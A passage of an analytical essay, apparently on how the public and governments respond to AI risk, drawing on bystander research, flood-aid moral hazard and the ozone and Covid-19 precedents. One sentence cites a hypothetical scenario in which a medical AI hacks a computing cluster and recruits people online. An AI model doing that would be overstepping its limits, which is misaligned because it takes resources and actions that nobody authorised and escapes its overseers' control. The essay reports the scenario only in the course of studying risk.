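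He advises people to act while still uncertain. He says anyone who intends to work on AI safety later should spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they can for making AGI safe, do some work on it and publish it, however inadequate it is. He adds that if everyone agreed it was time to act, so many people would join in that one more would make little difference.

### Grace's reply

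Katja Grace, who has helped run large surveys of AI researchers, agrees that people hide their fear and that this slows the response to danger. But in *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) argues that groups don't need an alarm to overcome this, and that even fire alarms don't reliably do so.

In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a smoke alarm also rang. The person who was alone jumped up to investigate, while those surrounded by actors stayed in the room. Dominic Abrams, the professor in the film, told Grace that the participants were real but that he and his colleagues had not written up the experiment. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm waited for instructions, then left promptly when someone in a vest told them to go. Grace also cites a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. She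 is not sure that their reluctance to leave caused the deaths. Her examples show that alarms can fail, but not how often they do.

They also create a logical problem for Yudkowsky's theory. If everyone knows that people sometimes ignore alarms, nobody who hears one can be sure that the others think it is time to leave, so the alarm doesn't create the common knowledge he describes. Grace thinks alarms get people out for several other reasons. They wake people who are asleep, the noise is unbearable, and in a school or dormitory somebody in authority will be angry with those who stay. An alarm also gives a nervous person a reason to look around other than their own judgement.

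Grace says that without an alarm, concern usually builds in small steps. One person casually asks whether anyone can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Worry about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, began with a few people concerned about some experiments and grew until scientists held a conference on it at Asilomar, although other scientists objected to the end. Concern can also die down in small steps. When Grace and some colleagues heard a very loud bang in a foreign city, they joked about it and changed the subject, while she quietly looked for information on her phone.

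Once a few people have walked out, others can join them without being the first. Those outside may also begin to approve of each other and look down on those who stayed. This makes leaving easier, but it can turn discussion of the danger into a dispute between two camps, as Grace thinks happened with climate change.

She isn't sure that fear of seeming afraid is the main obstacle. Students in the seizure experiment held back although the others couldn't see them. People also hesitate to wear a cape in public or to be the first to dance, so they may dislike standing out in general. Perhaps people overreact when alone, and being in a group corrects this. The smoke experiment can't rule this out, since there was no fire.

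Grace objects most strongly to the step from "there will be no alarm" to "act now", because the absence of an alarm is not evidence of a fire. Someone with good reasons to think the danger is small still has those reasons after reading Yudkowsky. She advises people to ask whether they would be embarrassed to express deep concern about AI among their friends, and to adjust their level of concern for that pressure. She also advises them to voice slightly embarrassing worries and to respond to other people's with curiosity instead of laughter.

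Institutions can make caution easier by setting rules before an emergency, when people can do so without looking frightened. Grace suggests that a company could give someone the authority to stop a project on safety grounds. Researchers could also build the missing alarm by choosing measurable thresholds for AI systems and getting people in authority to agree in advance what precautions to take when a system reaches one.

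In a footnote, Grace says she is more worried about AI than most people and suspects that society will agree to act too late. So even if her account of how groups respond is right, it is reassuring about AI only if concern grows faster than the danger, and neither essay can show whether it will.

### How far the analogy holds

Schubert (2022), in *On bystander effects regarding AI risk*, notes that people have used the bystander effect to explain why society doesn't invest more in reducing AI risk, and asks how worried we should be about the effect. By contrast, Schubert's earlier essay, *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), argues that forecasters often wrongly assume people will sleepwalk into a disaster, because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Schubert's examples include the Y2K bug, a flaw in how computers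 stored dates that programmers fixed before 2000.

Schubert accepts that sleepwalking can happen. He thinks it is more likely when a disaster comes too fast, is hard to see coming, or seems less pressing to voters than their immediate concerns. It is also more likely, in his view, when the parties are in conflict or the problem turns out to be technically harder than expected. He mentions AGI as a possible example of a danger that is hard to see coming, and it could plausibly meet the other conditions too. So his general case for optimism offers limited reassurance about AI.

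AI risk most resembles the smoke-filled room in that the evidence is ambiguous. In a survey described in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that for most of them it was not an existential threat. Both results can be true, since a researcher can see a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about something else. But people can cite the first survey as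 a reason for alarm and the second as a reason to stay calm.

The comparison is weaker because the students had minutes to react, while people have had years to read about AI, argue and organise, which gives Grace's gradual process a chance to work. But no one ever has to decide today when a danger is slow. A post on an LSE blog makes a similar point about climate change, suggesting that people may put off buying heat pumps because they would look foolish if global warming turned out to be a false alarm. The post is extrapolating from experiments that lasted only minutes.

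AI risk also has no single victim calling for help. The smoke experiment had none either, since the students themselves appeared to be in danger, so this difference matters less than it might seem. But the lack of a victim may make people harder to motivate. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial in March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. The essay suggests that people need someone to rescue, and that a story in which everyone dies leaves them feeling powerless.

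People thinking about AI are somewhere between the students in the smoke experiment, who could see each other's faces, and those in the seizure experiment, who couldn't see each other. They hear what others say in public but don't know what others privately believe. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, one participant thought that AI researchers sounded far too calm in public for a profession in which half gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from their own work. Another doubted that the survey data supported that comparison. If researchers are more worried than they sound, this is pluralistic ignorance, and publishing anonymous survey results should help to correct it.

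The analogy is weakest on what a bystander can do. Any student could report the smoke, and one report was enough. Few people can test an advanced AI model, so it is reasonable to leave that work to specialists, as long as they are doing it. But the specialists disagree about the danger, and some work for the companies building the models. A worried citizen also has nobody obvious to report to, and one person acting alone cannot make AI safe.

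### Three reasons for doing nothing

People who do nothing about AI may be thinking "others will act", "others look calm" or "my share is too small to matter". These are different beliefs, though it is easy to group them together as the bystander effect.

| Reason | What the person believes | What could change their mind |
|---|---|---|
| "Others will act" | The danger is real, but someone else will deal with it | Learning that nobody is dealing with it, or that they need help |
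| "Others look calm" | There is probably no serious danger | Learning that others are privately worried, or seeing strong evidence of danger |
| "My share is too small to matter" | The danger is real, but one person can't affect the outcome | Finding an act that makes a difference, or enough people to act with |

Someone who thinks "others will act" believes that *p*, the chance of a good outcome without their own help, is already close to 1. Someone who thinks "my share is too small" believes that *q*, the chance with their help, is barely higher than *p*, whatever *p* is. Before making either judgement, people judge whether there is a danger at all, and the calm of others affects that earlier judgement.

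News that governments are doing nothing can therefore have opposite effects. It might motivate people who were relying on governments but discourage those who already felt powerless. People who see no danger may take it as further evidence that there is none. Someone who correctly believes their own influence is small may still have reason to act, since a tiny chance of changing an enormous outcome can be worth taking.

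Free-riding is a different problem, because a free rider knows about the danger and could help but would rather leave the work to others. Clemson News' *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem* compares AI with climate change, where some countries can benefit from others' emissions cuts while continuing to emit. Since free riders already know about the danger, better information won't solve the problem, but a binding agreement might.

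By contrast, telling people about the bystander effect does seem to weaken it, as Yudkowsky notes in his earlier essay on Read the Sequences. People who know about the effect are no more likely to be held responsible, so he takes this as evidence that bystanders are doing more than trying to avoid blame.

### How the 2017 prediction has held up

Yudkowsky's central prediction was that no sign before AGI itself would convince everyone that AGI was near, and it has held so far. He imagined that even when AGI was close, sceptics would point out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and people still disagree about how near AGI is. One reader commented under his essay that ChatGPT seemed smart in conversation and asked if it was already AGI, and another replied that such models only predict what people would say.

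He was less accurate about how people would behave without an alarm. He wrote that people would never, before the end, be able to talk about AGI being imminent, and act on it, without fear of looking stupid. In 2023 AI experts and public figures signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, and AI company staff have since appealed to governments in a statement called Pacing the Frontier. Some of these people may have feared embarrassment, but they spoke anyway, as one would expect from Grace's account.

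Yudkowsky also predicted that any general panic would have little to do with real progress and might be set off by a Hollywood film. But *AI scares and changing public beliefs* describes the uproar over a real system, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat, whose early behaviour seemed to lead some sceptics to take the danger more seriously.

How embarrassing it is to express concern about AI now depends heavily on who is listening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a Harvard event about Soares and Yudkowsky's book. After the event, their median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development was 70 percent. An unworried person would have stood out in that group, though people who choose to attend such an event are not typical.

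Few people have joined public protests about AI risk. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a San Francisco protest small enough to fit into a couple of train carriages. Concern can also fall. In surveys of more than 10,000 people in five countries, the share worried about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

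People also disagree about how the public would react to a serious incident. Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) quotes a scenario by the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn in which a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster and tries to recruit people over the internet for an unexplained experiment. In the scenario, the public soon forgets about it. Schubert found that implausible and expected a much stronger reaction.

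One part of Yudkowsky's prediction can't be tested yet. He allowed that it might become acceptable to say AGI was ten years away, but only very shortly before it arrived. The open concern since 2023 will fit his forecast if AGI arrives within a few years, but if it takes decades, people will have spoken up much earlier than he expected.

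## Disaster aid: does expecting rescue make people less careful?

Embarrassment and other people's calm can stop someone from acting on a danger. Expecting a government to step in might do the same. Researchers have measured this best for floods, because governments often pay for part of the damage, households can insure or protect their homes beforehand, and economists can compare records of the payments and the precautions.

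The general problem is moral hazard. A driver whose insurer pays for every scratch has less reason to park carefully, because the insurer gets the savings from the driver's effort. Disaster aid can have the same effect on a whole town. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The hidden costs of good intentions* gives the example of two coastal towns. Residents of one know they will be largely on their own after a storm. Residents of the other expect quick relief after decades of generous aid, so they have less reason to insure. Economists call this effect "charity hazard". Charity hazard differs from the volunteer's dilemma, in which people hope somebody else will do the work, because here they expect somebody else to bear the loss.

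### The Samaritan's dilemma

In his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, the economist James Buchanan looked at the problem from the helper's side. His helper wants people in need to make an effort of their own, but would rather help someone who makes none than watch that person suffer. *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, by Sescon, sets out Buchanan's version as a game in which each side ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). With a government as the helper and a homeowner as the person in need, the rankings are as follows.

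| | Homeowner prepares | Homeowner does not prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Government helps | Government 4, homeowner 3 | Government 3, homeowner 4 |
| Government refuses | Government 2, homeowner 2 | Government 1, homeowner 1 |

The government prefers to help whether or not the homeowner prepares. The homeowner knows this and so prefers not to prepare. The government ends up with its second-best outcome, paying for damage that the homeowner could have avoided.

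The government would do better if it could promise to help only people who had prepared. The homeowner would then get 3 for preparing and 1 for not preparing, and so would prepare. But once a flood has hit an unprepared homeowner, the government gets 1 for keeping its promise and 3 for breaking it. It will probably break the promise, and the homeowner can see that in advance. According to a ProMarket article on his essay, Buchanan thought that people had become too "soft" to accept the short-term pain of refusing to help.

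Congress created a national flood insurance programme in 1968 to get the United States out of this position, according to the Cato Institute's *National Flood Insurance Program*. Four years later, Tropical Storm Agnes flooded parts of Pennsylvania and New York where few homes had flood insurance. With a presidential election five months away, the government offered victims loans at 1 percent interest and $5,000 that they did not have to repay. *Rules Rather Than Discretion* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2006) describes this episode and notes that the Senate voted nearly $60 billion in aid within days of Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

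The dilemma arises only when help replaces the recipient's own effort. Sescon gives the example of a farmer who works four hours a day and still can't quite feed the family. If a donor sends more food than the family is short of, the farmer may cut back to two hours. If the family has unused land and the donor instead sends a tractor and training, working eight hours may become worthwhile.

### When a precaution pays

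A simple rule describes the homeowner's choice. Let *r* be the chance of a loss in a given year, *L* the size of the loss, *p* the chance that aid will come, and *a* the share of the loss that aid would cover. A precaution that costs *c* a year and prevents the loss is worth buying if

*r* × *L* × (1 − *p* × *a*) > *c*

Suppose a house has a 2 percent chance each year of a flood that would do $200,000 of damage, and that protecting it costs $1,200 a year. Without aid, the owner's expected loss is $4,000 a year, so protection is worth buying. If the owner is certain that aid will come and will cover 80 percent of the damage, *p* × *a* is 0.8 and the owner's expected loss falls to $800, which is less than protection costs. Protection is still worthwhile for society, because aid doesn't reduce the damage a flood does. The owner is better off without protection once *p* × *a* exceeds 0.7.

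Actual grants in the United States have been far too small for that. In 2012 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could give a household no more than $31,900, and the average grant for repairing a damaged home was about $4,000, according to *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2013). Even if the owner in the example were certain to get the maximum, it would cover only 16 percent of the damage, leaving an expected loss of about $3,360 a year. An owner who skips the protection because of aid has probably overestimated the aid. According to a US National Science Foundation press release (NSF, 1997), some homeowners made this mistake, going without insurance because they assumed they would get grants for rebuilding, when most government aid came as loans.

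The rule treats a half chance of full compensation and a guaranteed payment of half the loss as equal, because *p* × *a* is 0.5 in both cases. Someone who dislikes risk should be more eager to insure in the first case, because they might have to bear the whole loss. Robinson, Botzen and Zhou (2021), in *An experimental study of charity hazard*, tested a more general model with 200 students in Amsterdam, who made insurance decisions with money at stake. Students wanted less flood insurance when government compensation was certain, and also when it was uncertain but they knew the odds. Contrary to the theory, risk-averse students did not insure more when compensation was uncertain with known odds than when it was certain. When students did not know the odds, the prospect of compensation did not reduce their demand for insurance.

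### What aid does to insurance

Charity hazard is harder to measure outside the laboratory, because aid and insurance affect each other. A town where most people have insurance needs less aid after a flood, and a town that floods often may have a lot of both. An early study by Browne and Hoyt compared US states and found more flood insurance where more aid had gone, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

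Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, got round the problem by using differences in aid that come from politics. The US government tends to give more disaster aid in election years and in states that could decide the election. The electoral calendar shouldn't affect how much flood insurance a family wants, except through the aid it brings, so these differences work somewhat like a random experiment. Economists call such a source of variation an instrumental variable.

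The study combined data on flood insurance purchases across the United States from 2000 to 2011 with records of FEMA grants to households and low-interest disaster loans from the Small Business Administration. Grants reduced the average coverage people bought the following year by $4,000 to $5,000. That is only about 3 percent, but it is more than the average flood grant of $2,984. Loans had no systematic effect, which fits moral hazard, since people who must repay a loan still bear most of the loss themselves.

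Grants did not reduce the number of households with insurance. However, aid recipients had to buy a policy, and Kousky and colleagues don't know how many would have done so without the requirement. The requirement may also explain why another analysis, *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US*, found that counties had 5.2 percent more policies the year after federal money arrived.

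The size of the grant seems to matter too. In the earlier version of their study, which covered only Florida, Kousky and colleagues found that average coverage fell by nearly $18,700 in the areas with the largest grants and rose by more than $20,500 in those with the smallest. They suggest that people see aid as a substitute for insurance when grants are large and learn that it isn't one when grants are small.

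All these figures describe what people did after receiving aid, which is not the same as expecting it. *Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance* (Landry, Turner and Petrolia, 2021) used a survey that asked about expectations directly. It studied 548 households near the Gulf Coast and left out any that might have received aid before, so that the requirement for aid recipients to buy insurance couldn't distort the result. About 62 percent put their chance of qualifying for a repair grant at 3 or higher on a five-point scale. These households were 25 to 42 percent less likely than the others to have flood insurance.

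The Gulf Coast result depends heavily on the statistical method. An earlier analysis of the same survey, which Landry and Petrolia had taken part in, did not use instrumental variables and found that people who expected aid were *more* likely to have insurance. Robinson and colleagues mention one possible reason, which is that people who rely on aid are ashamed to admit it.

### People who never think about aid

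Kunreuther and Pauly doubt that most uninsured people are counting on the government. In a survey that Kunreuther and others published in 1978, most homeowners in areas prone to earthquakes and hurricanes did not expect federal aid after a disaster. Poorer owners without insurance typically gave explanations such as "I live from pay day to pay day."

Kunreuther and Pauly think that people first ask whether a disaster is likely enough to worry about. If the chance seems to fall below some threshold, they treat it as zero. That makes *r* zero in the rule above, so the precaution looks worthless whatever the person believes about aid. Kunreuther had also worked on an experiment in which people judging the danger from a chemical plant saw no difference between a 1 in 10,000 risk and a 1 in a million risk, or between an insurance premium of $15 and one of 15 cents.

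When Katrina struck, only 40 percent of residents in Orleans Parish had flood insurance, even though the government subsidised it. Expecting aid is unlikely to explain coverage that low if the national estimate of a 3 percent fall in coverage is roughly right, although that estimate is weak evidence about people who never bought a policy.

The findings may differ partly because they come from different periods. Federal disaster declarations rose from 191 in the 1960s to 597 in the decade to 2010, when the Gulf Coast survey took place. People may have come to expect aid because they had seen the government give it so often.

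People who buy less insurance may still take care in other ways. Andor, Osberghaus and Simora (2017), in *Natural disasters and governmental aid*, found that German homeowners in flood-prone areas were less likely to insure if they expected aid, but that aid was associated with more physical protection of homes. *Aid, natural disasters and the samaritan's dilemma* compared countries, using deaths from disasters between 1980 and 2002 as a measure of preparation. Dependence on foreign aid seemed to weaken preparation for storms, but the evidence on floods and earthquakes was mixed.

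### Trusting the government with what one doesn't understand

Homeowners can picture a flood, but with a problem as technical as AI, people may rely on the government because they don't understand the danger. Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, proposed that people who find an issue too complex feel dependent on the government, then come to trust it more, and then avoid information that could upset that trust.

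In the first experiment, 48 students in Canada read about two experimental energy sources in either simple or technical language. Those who read the technical version understood less but trusted the government more to manage the technology (6.3 versus 5.4 on a nine-point scale). A second experiment, in which 46 students read about a type of biofuel, gave a similar result. Students who read the technical text also saw the public as more dependent on the government.

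The students in the second experiment learned that politicians, not scientists, made the final decisions on energy. Those who had read the technical text approved of this arrangement more than the others did, so sensible deference to experts does not seem to explain the effect.

The other studies tested whether people avoid information. In a survey of 163 Americans, those who found energy policy complicated were more inclined to "turn a blind eye" to an oil shortage, but only if they had read that oil would run out in 40 years, even though that urgency ought to have made them want to learn more. When the figure was 240 years, complexity made no clear difference.

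Another 197 Americans read either a simple or a complex account of the economy while the country was recovering from a recession. Among those the recession had hit hardest, the complex account reduced interest in articles with gloomy or vague headlines, but not in articles with cheerful ones. It made those least affected more willing to read the gloomy articles.

The last experiment tested all the steps together with 58 Canadian adults. Those who read the complex account ticked about five things they could do to get through the recession, compared with seven in the other group. They also felt more dependent on the government, trusted it more and were keener to avoid economic news.

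The samples are small and several results are barely statistically significant, so the exact effect sizes are unreliable. Shepherd and Kay also measured dependence and trust without changing them, so the experiments can't show that dependence causes trust or that trust causes avoidance. People who want to avoid bad news may still take precautions, but they will find it harder to learn that they are relying on help that may not come.

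### Faith in scientific progress

People can also expect science to rescue them. Meijers and Rutjens ran four experiments on this in *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014). The following results come from the manuscript in Rutjens's doctoral thesis, *Start making sense* (2012).

In three of the experiments, students read one of two invented newspaper articles. One described rapid scientific progress on cancer, HIV and climate change, while the other said progress was real but often too slow for urgent problems. Among 41 students, those who read the optimistic article expressed less concern for the environment, averaging 5.2 on a seven-point scale compared with 6.0 for the others. They also chose fewer organic products in an imaginary shopping trip, about two out of six compared with three, though this difference was not quite statistically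 significant.

In another experiment, 84 students imagined running a factory and decided what percentage of the time to use expensive pollution filters. They chose 70 percent on average after reading the optimistic article and 83 percent after reading the cautious one.

Meijers and Rutjens suggest that the optimistic students were influenced by a desire to feel that the world is orderly, rather than by the more obvious belief that their own efforts were unnecessary. Faith in science can make the world feel orderly, and so can taking action, so people who have one need the other less. When students first recalled an event they had fully controlled, the two articles no longer led to different choices about the filters. In a separate experiment with 102 students, the optimistic article reduced the feeling that life is random.

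The fourth experiment is weaker evidence. In it, 106 students unscrambled sentences about order or disorder and then answered questions about the environment. Those whose sentences were about disorder gave slightly greener answers. Psychologists have often failed to reproduce well-known results from this technique, called priming.

None of the experiments with the articles included a group that read something neutral, so the difference could mean that optimism made students complacent, that the cautious article worried them into action, or both. The students also made only hypothetical choices, minutes after reading.

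No participant in either set of experiments was asked about AI. To test the effect directly, researchers could tell one randomly chosen group that governments have AI risk under control, tell another that they don't, and give a third no information. Researchers could then give everyone a real chance to act, such as by writing to a legislator, and compare how many in each group did.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

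Flood aid works because the rest of the country is still there to pay for repairs. After an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, nobody would be left to send or receive aid, so *a* in the rule would be zero, and the prospect of aid would be no reason to skip a precaution. The comparison holds better for smaller disasters, from which a society can recover.

People who expect a rescue from AI risk mostly expect someone to prevent the disaster. Sundar Pichai of Google seems to mean this when he predicts that humanity will rally. The arithmetic is similar. If *s* is the chance that somebody else prevents the disaster, a precaution is worth buying when *r* × *L* × (1 − *s*) is greater than *c*. For the homeowner with $200,000 at risk, protection stops being worth its price once *s* passes 70 percent. With a possible loss of $20 million and the same 2 percent risk and price, *s* would have to pass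 99.7 percent.

The stakes in an AI catastrophe would be far higher still, so only near-certainty of rescue could justify skipping a precaution that worked and took little money or effort. For most people, a better reason to hesitate than the hope of rescue is that hardly anyone can reduce the risk from AI by more than a tiny amount, whereas the homeowner's protection prevents the whole loss.

Buchanan's dilemma also assumes that the helper can help. A government has no reason to refuse to prevent human extinction, but it might not understand the danger in time or know how to stop it. A long record of generous flood aid is evidence that governments are willing to help, but not that they could prevent extinction. The Floridians who received small grants seem to have corrected their expectations afterwards, but nobody could do that after extinction, so people could learn only from lesser incidents.

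Nobody knows the odds that a government will step in successfully, just as some of the Amsterdam students didn't know their odds of compensation. Those students insured as much as if there had been no prospect of aid. If people react to AI in the same way, a vague hope of rescue may do little harm, though a confident official assurance may do more.

Work on AI safety benefits everyone, so it is closer to charity and volunteering than to flood insurance, which mainly protects the household that buys it. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* reviews studies of how higher government spending on social welfare affects donations and volunteering. Some found a small fall in private contributions, some found no fall, and some found an increase. Government action on AI might likewise encourage private effort if it resembled Sescon's tractor more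 than the food parcel. For example, legal protection for employees who report dangers would make speaking up more worthwhile.

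## Ozone and Covid-19: two alarms with different results

People arguing about how governments would respond to a danger from AI often cite two global alarms. In 1974 chemists warned that common industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, and 13 years later governments agreed to cut them, before anyone could identify a single victim. Covid-19 killed between 15 and 35 million people, yet governments have since done much less to prevent another pandemic than one would expect after so many deaths.

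### From spray cans to a treaty

The ozone layer is a region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1970s manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, because these gases don't burn and aren't poisonous. They are also so stable that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would happen to them. The gases would drift upwards for years until ultraviolet light split off their chlorine, which would then attack ozone in two steps:

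Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, and the chemical industry objected to regulation based on a hypothesis. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans anyway, and in 1975 the household-goods company S. C. Johnson dropped CFCs from its products. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada took similar steps. These were binding rules, level 3 on the scale of responses, and they came within a few years of the warning. But spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up because they had cheap alternatives. Other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world CFC production was rising again.

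In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts. Two months later Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted such a loss. NASA's satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

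On 16 September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. They acted before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole, and some suspected natural changes in the winds. Research flights over Antarctica were still collecting the decisive evidence when the delegates met, and a scientific panel confirmed the role of CFCs in March 1988. The hole probably added urgency, but the American negotiators based their case on the older prediction of a slow worldwide loss of ozone.

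They then tightened the treaty repeatedly. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to help pay for the change. The first replacements also damaged ozone, though less, so governments scheduled an end to those as well. The next replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains. The 2016 Kigali Amendment reduces their use.

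### Why the ozone treaty worked

A few chemical firms made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter, so governments had few producers to watch. Scientists could track the ozone layer with instruments and estimate how many extra skin cancers a given loss of ozone would cause. President Reagan's economic advisers concluded that a treaty would be worth far more than it cost. Their conclusion helped Secretary of State George Shultz win over an administration that disliked regulation.

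The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later stopped exporting to them too. These rules largely solved the free-rider problem, because a country that kept making CFCs while others gave them up would lose most of its customers.

Regulation lost its strongest opponent when DuPont changed sides. The company had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if science showed they were harmful, but then spent a decade opposing regulation. In 1986 it came to support international limits. Critics suspect a commercial motive, because a treaty would create a market for more expensive substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to develop. In early March 1988 its chairman still told US senators that the evidence did not justify stopping production. The scientific panel reported later that month, and within days DuPont announced that it would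 stop.

The ozone response reached level 4 because companies closed production lines they would otherwise have kept open. It has also survived a serious violation. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11, a banned gas, was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell again.

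Frontier AI also has few developers, and they depend on a narrow supply of advanced chips, but the other conditions are harder to meet. Nobody sells a safe substitute that does everything frontier AI does, so a developer has less to gain from a ban than DuPont had. And nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe the way scientists at an Antarctic station measure ozone.

### The ozone layer in 2026

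Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared, according to the UN's World Meteorological Organization in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) introduces the next edition, due in full at the end of 2026. It also covers how spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet would affect ozone.

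The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about the recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that helps to measure the hole, attributed its size to unusually strong polar winds and said that the layer was still on track to recover later this century. If levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000, the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger.

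The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, argue that industrial emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. These leaks and debris from spacecraft could together delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The treaty would still be a success, but governments will have to keep adjusting it.

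### Covid-19: a lost month and fast vaccines

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates about patients with an illness that looked like SARS, a dangerous respiratory disease that had spread from China in 2003. Police reprimanded him a few days later. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the outbreak on 31 December. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome by 11 January 2020, and on 20 January officials confirmed that it was spreading from person to person. A WHO committee met that week but could not agree whether the outbreak was an international emergency. The WHO declared one on 30 January, when it knew of 98 cases and no deaths in 18 countries outside China.

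Many governments then waited. An independent panel that reviewed the response for the WHO in 2021 called February 2020 a lost month. Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS, had started checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December. Italy imposed a national lockdown on 9 March, two days before the WHO first used the word "pandemic". Spain, France and Britain followed within about two weeks. The sequence resembles Grace's account of people leaving a room once others have left, though rising deaths in each country were also a strong reason to act.

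Once governments moved, they closed schools, businesses and borders, which is easily the equivalent of level 4. They also paid for vaccines before knowing whether the vaccines would work. Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March, and Britain approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months after the virus's genome appeared. The previous record, for the mumps vaccine, was about four years.

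Countries cooperated less well on sharing the vaccines than scientists had on making them. COVAX, an international scheme meant to distribute doses fairly, fell short after rich countries bought much of the early supply for their own citizens.

### Preventing the next pandemic

Governments had warnings before Covid-19. After SARS, they strengthened the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report dangerous outbreaks. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 led to more calls for preparation but no new treaty. After Covid-19, WHO members revised the regulations again in 2024 and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation.

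Under the agreement's central bargain, countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and participating drug companies offer the WHO a fifth of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. Members left the details to an annex, which they must adopt before any country can sign. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement for it to take effect, and in late 2026 it was still not in force. The United States has stayed out. Even when the agreement takes effect, the WHO will have no power to make a country follow it.

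Governments have also made surprisingly little use of practical measures such as stockpiling masks, testing sewage for new viruses, and cleaning indoor air with filters or ultraviolet light. Scientists still dispute whether Covid-19 came from an animal or a laboratory, but even a modest chance of a laboratory accident seems a strong reason to restrict the riskiest experiments in gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Soares and Yudkowsky wrote in If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* in August 2025 that this research continued largely unrestricted around the world, though the US government seemed inclined to stop paying for it.

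Prevention therefore sits mostly between levels 1 and 3. The health regulations are legally binding but carry no penalty, so they fall short of level 3, and the Pandemic Agreement has the same weakness. The governments that reached level 4 in responding to Covid-19 have not come close to it in preventing the next pandemic. This matters for AI because a response that starts after people begin to die can still save most people in a pandemic, but perhaps not after a loss of control over AI.

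### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation for results like these in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people in and around the US government. He described three "streams" that run largely independently of each other. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop solutions, often for years before anyone in power is interested. The third is politics, which includes elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. Major change becomes likely when the three come together in a "policy window". Usually a "policy entrepreneur", someone who has been waiting with a proposal, has to connect them before the window closes.

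Ozone fits this well. The ozone hole made the problem vivid, the Vienna Convention provided a framework, and DuPont's change of position improved the politics. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN's environment programme, brokered the compromises. For Covid-19, a window for lockdowns and vaccines opened in March 2020. By the time anyone could turn to prevention, the politics were much worse, because people were tired of the subject and divided by disputes over masks, vaccines and the origin of the virus.

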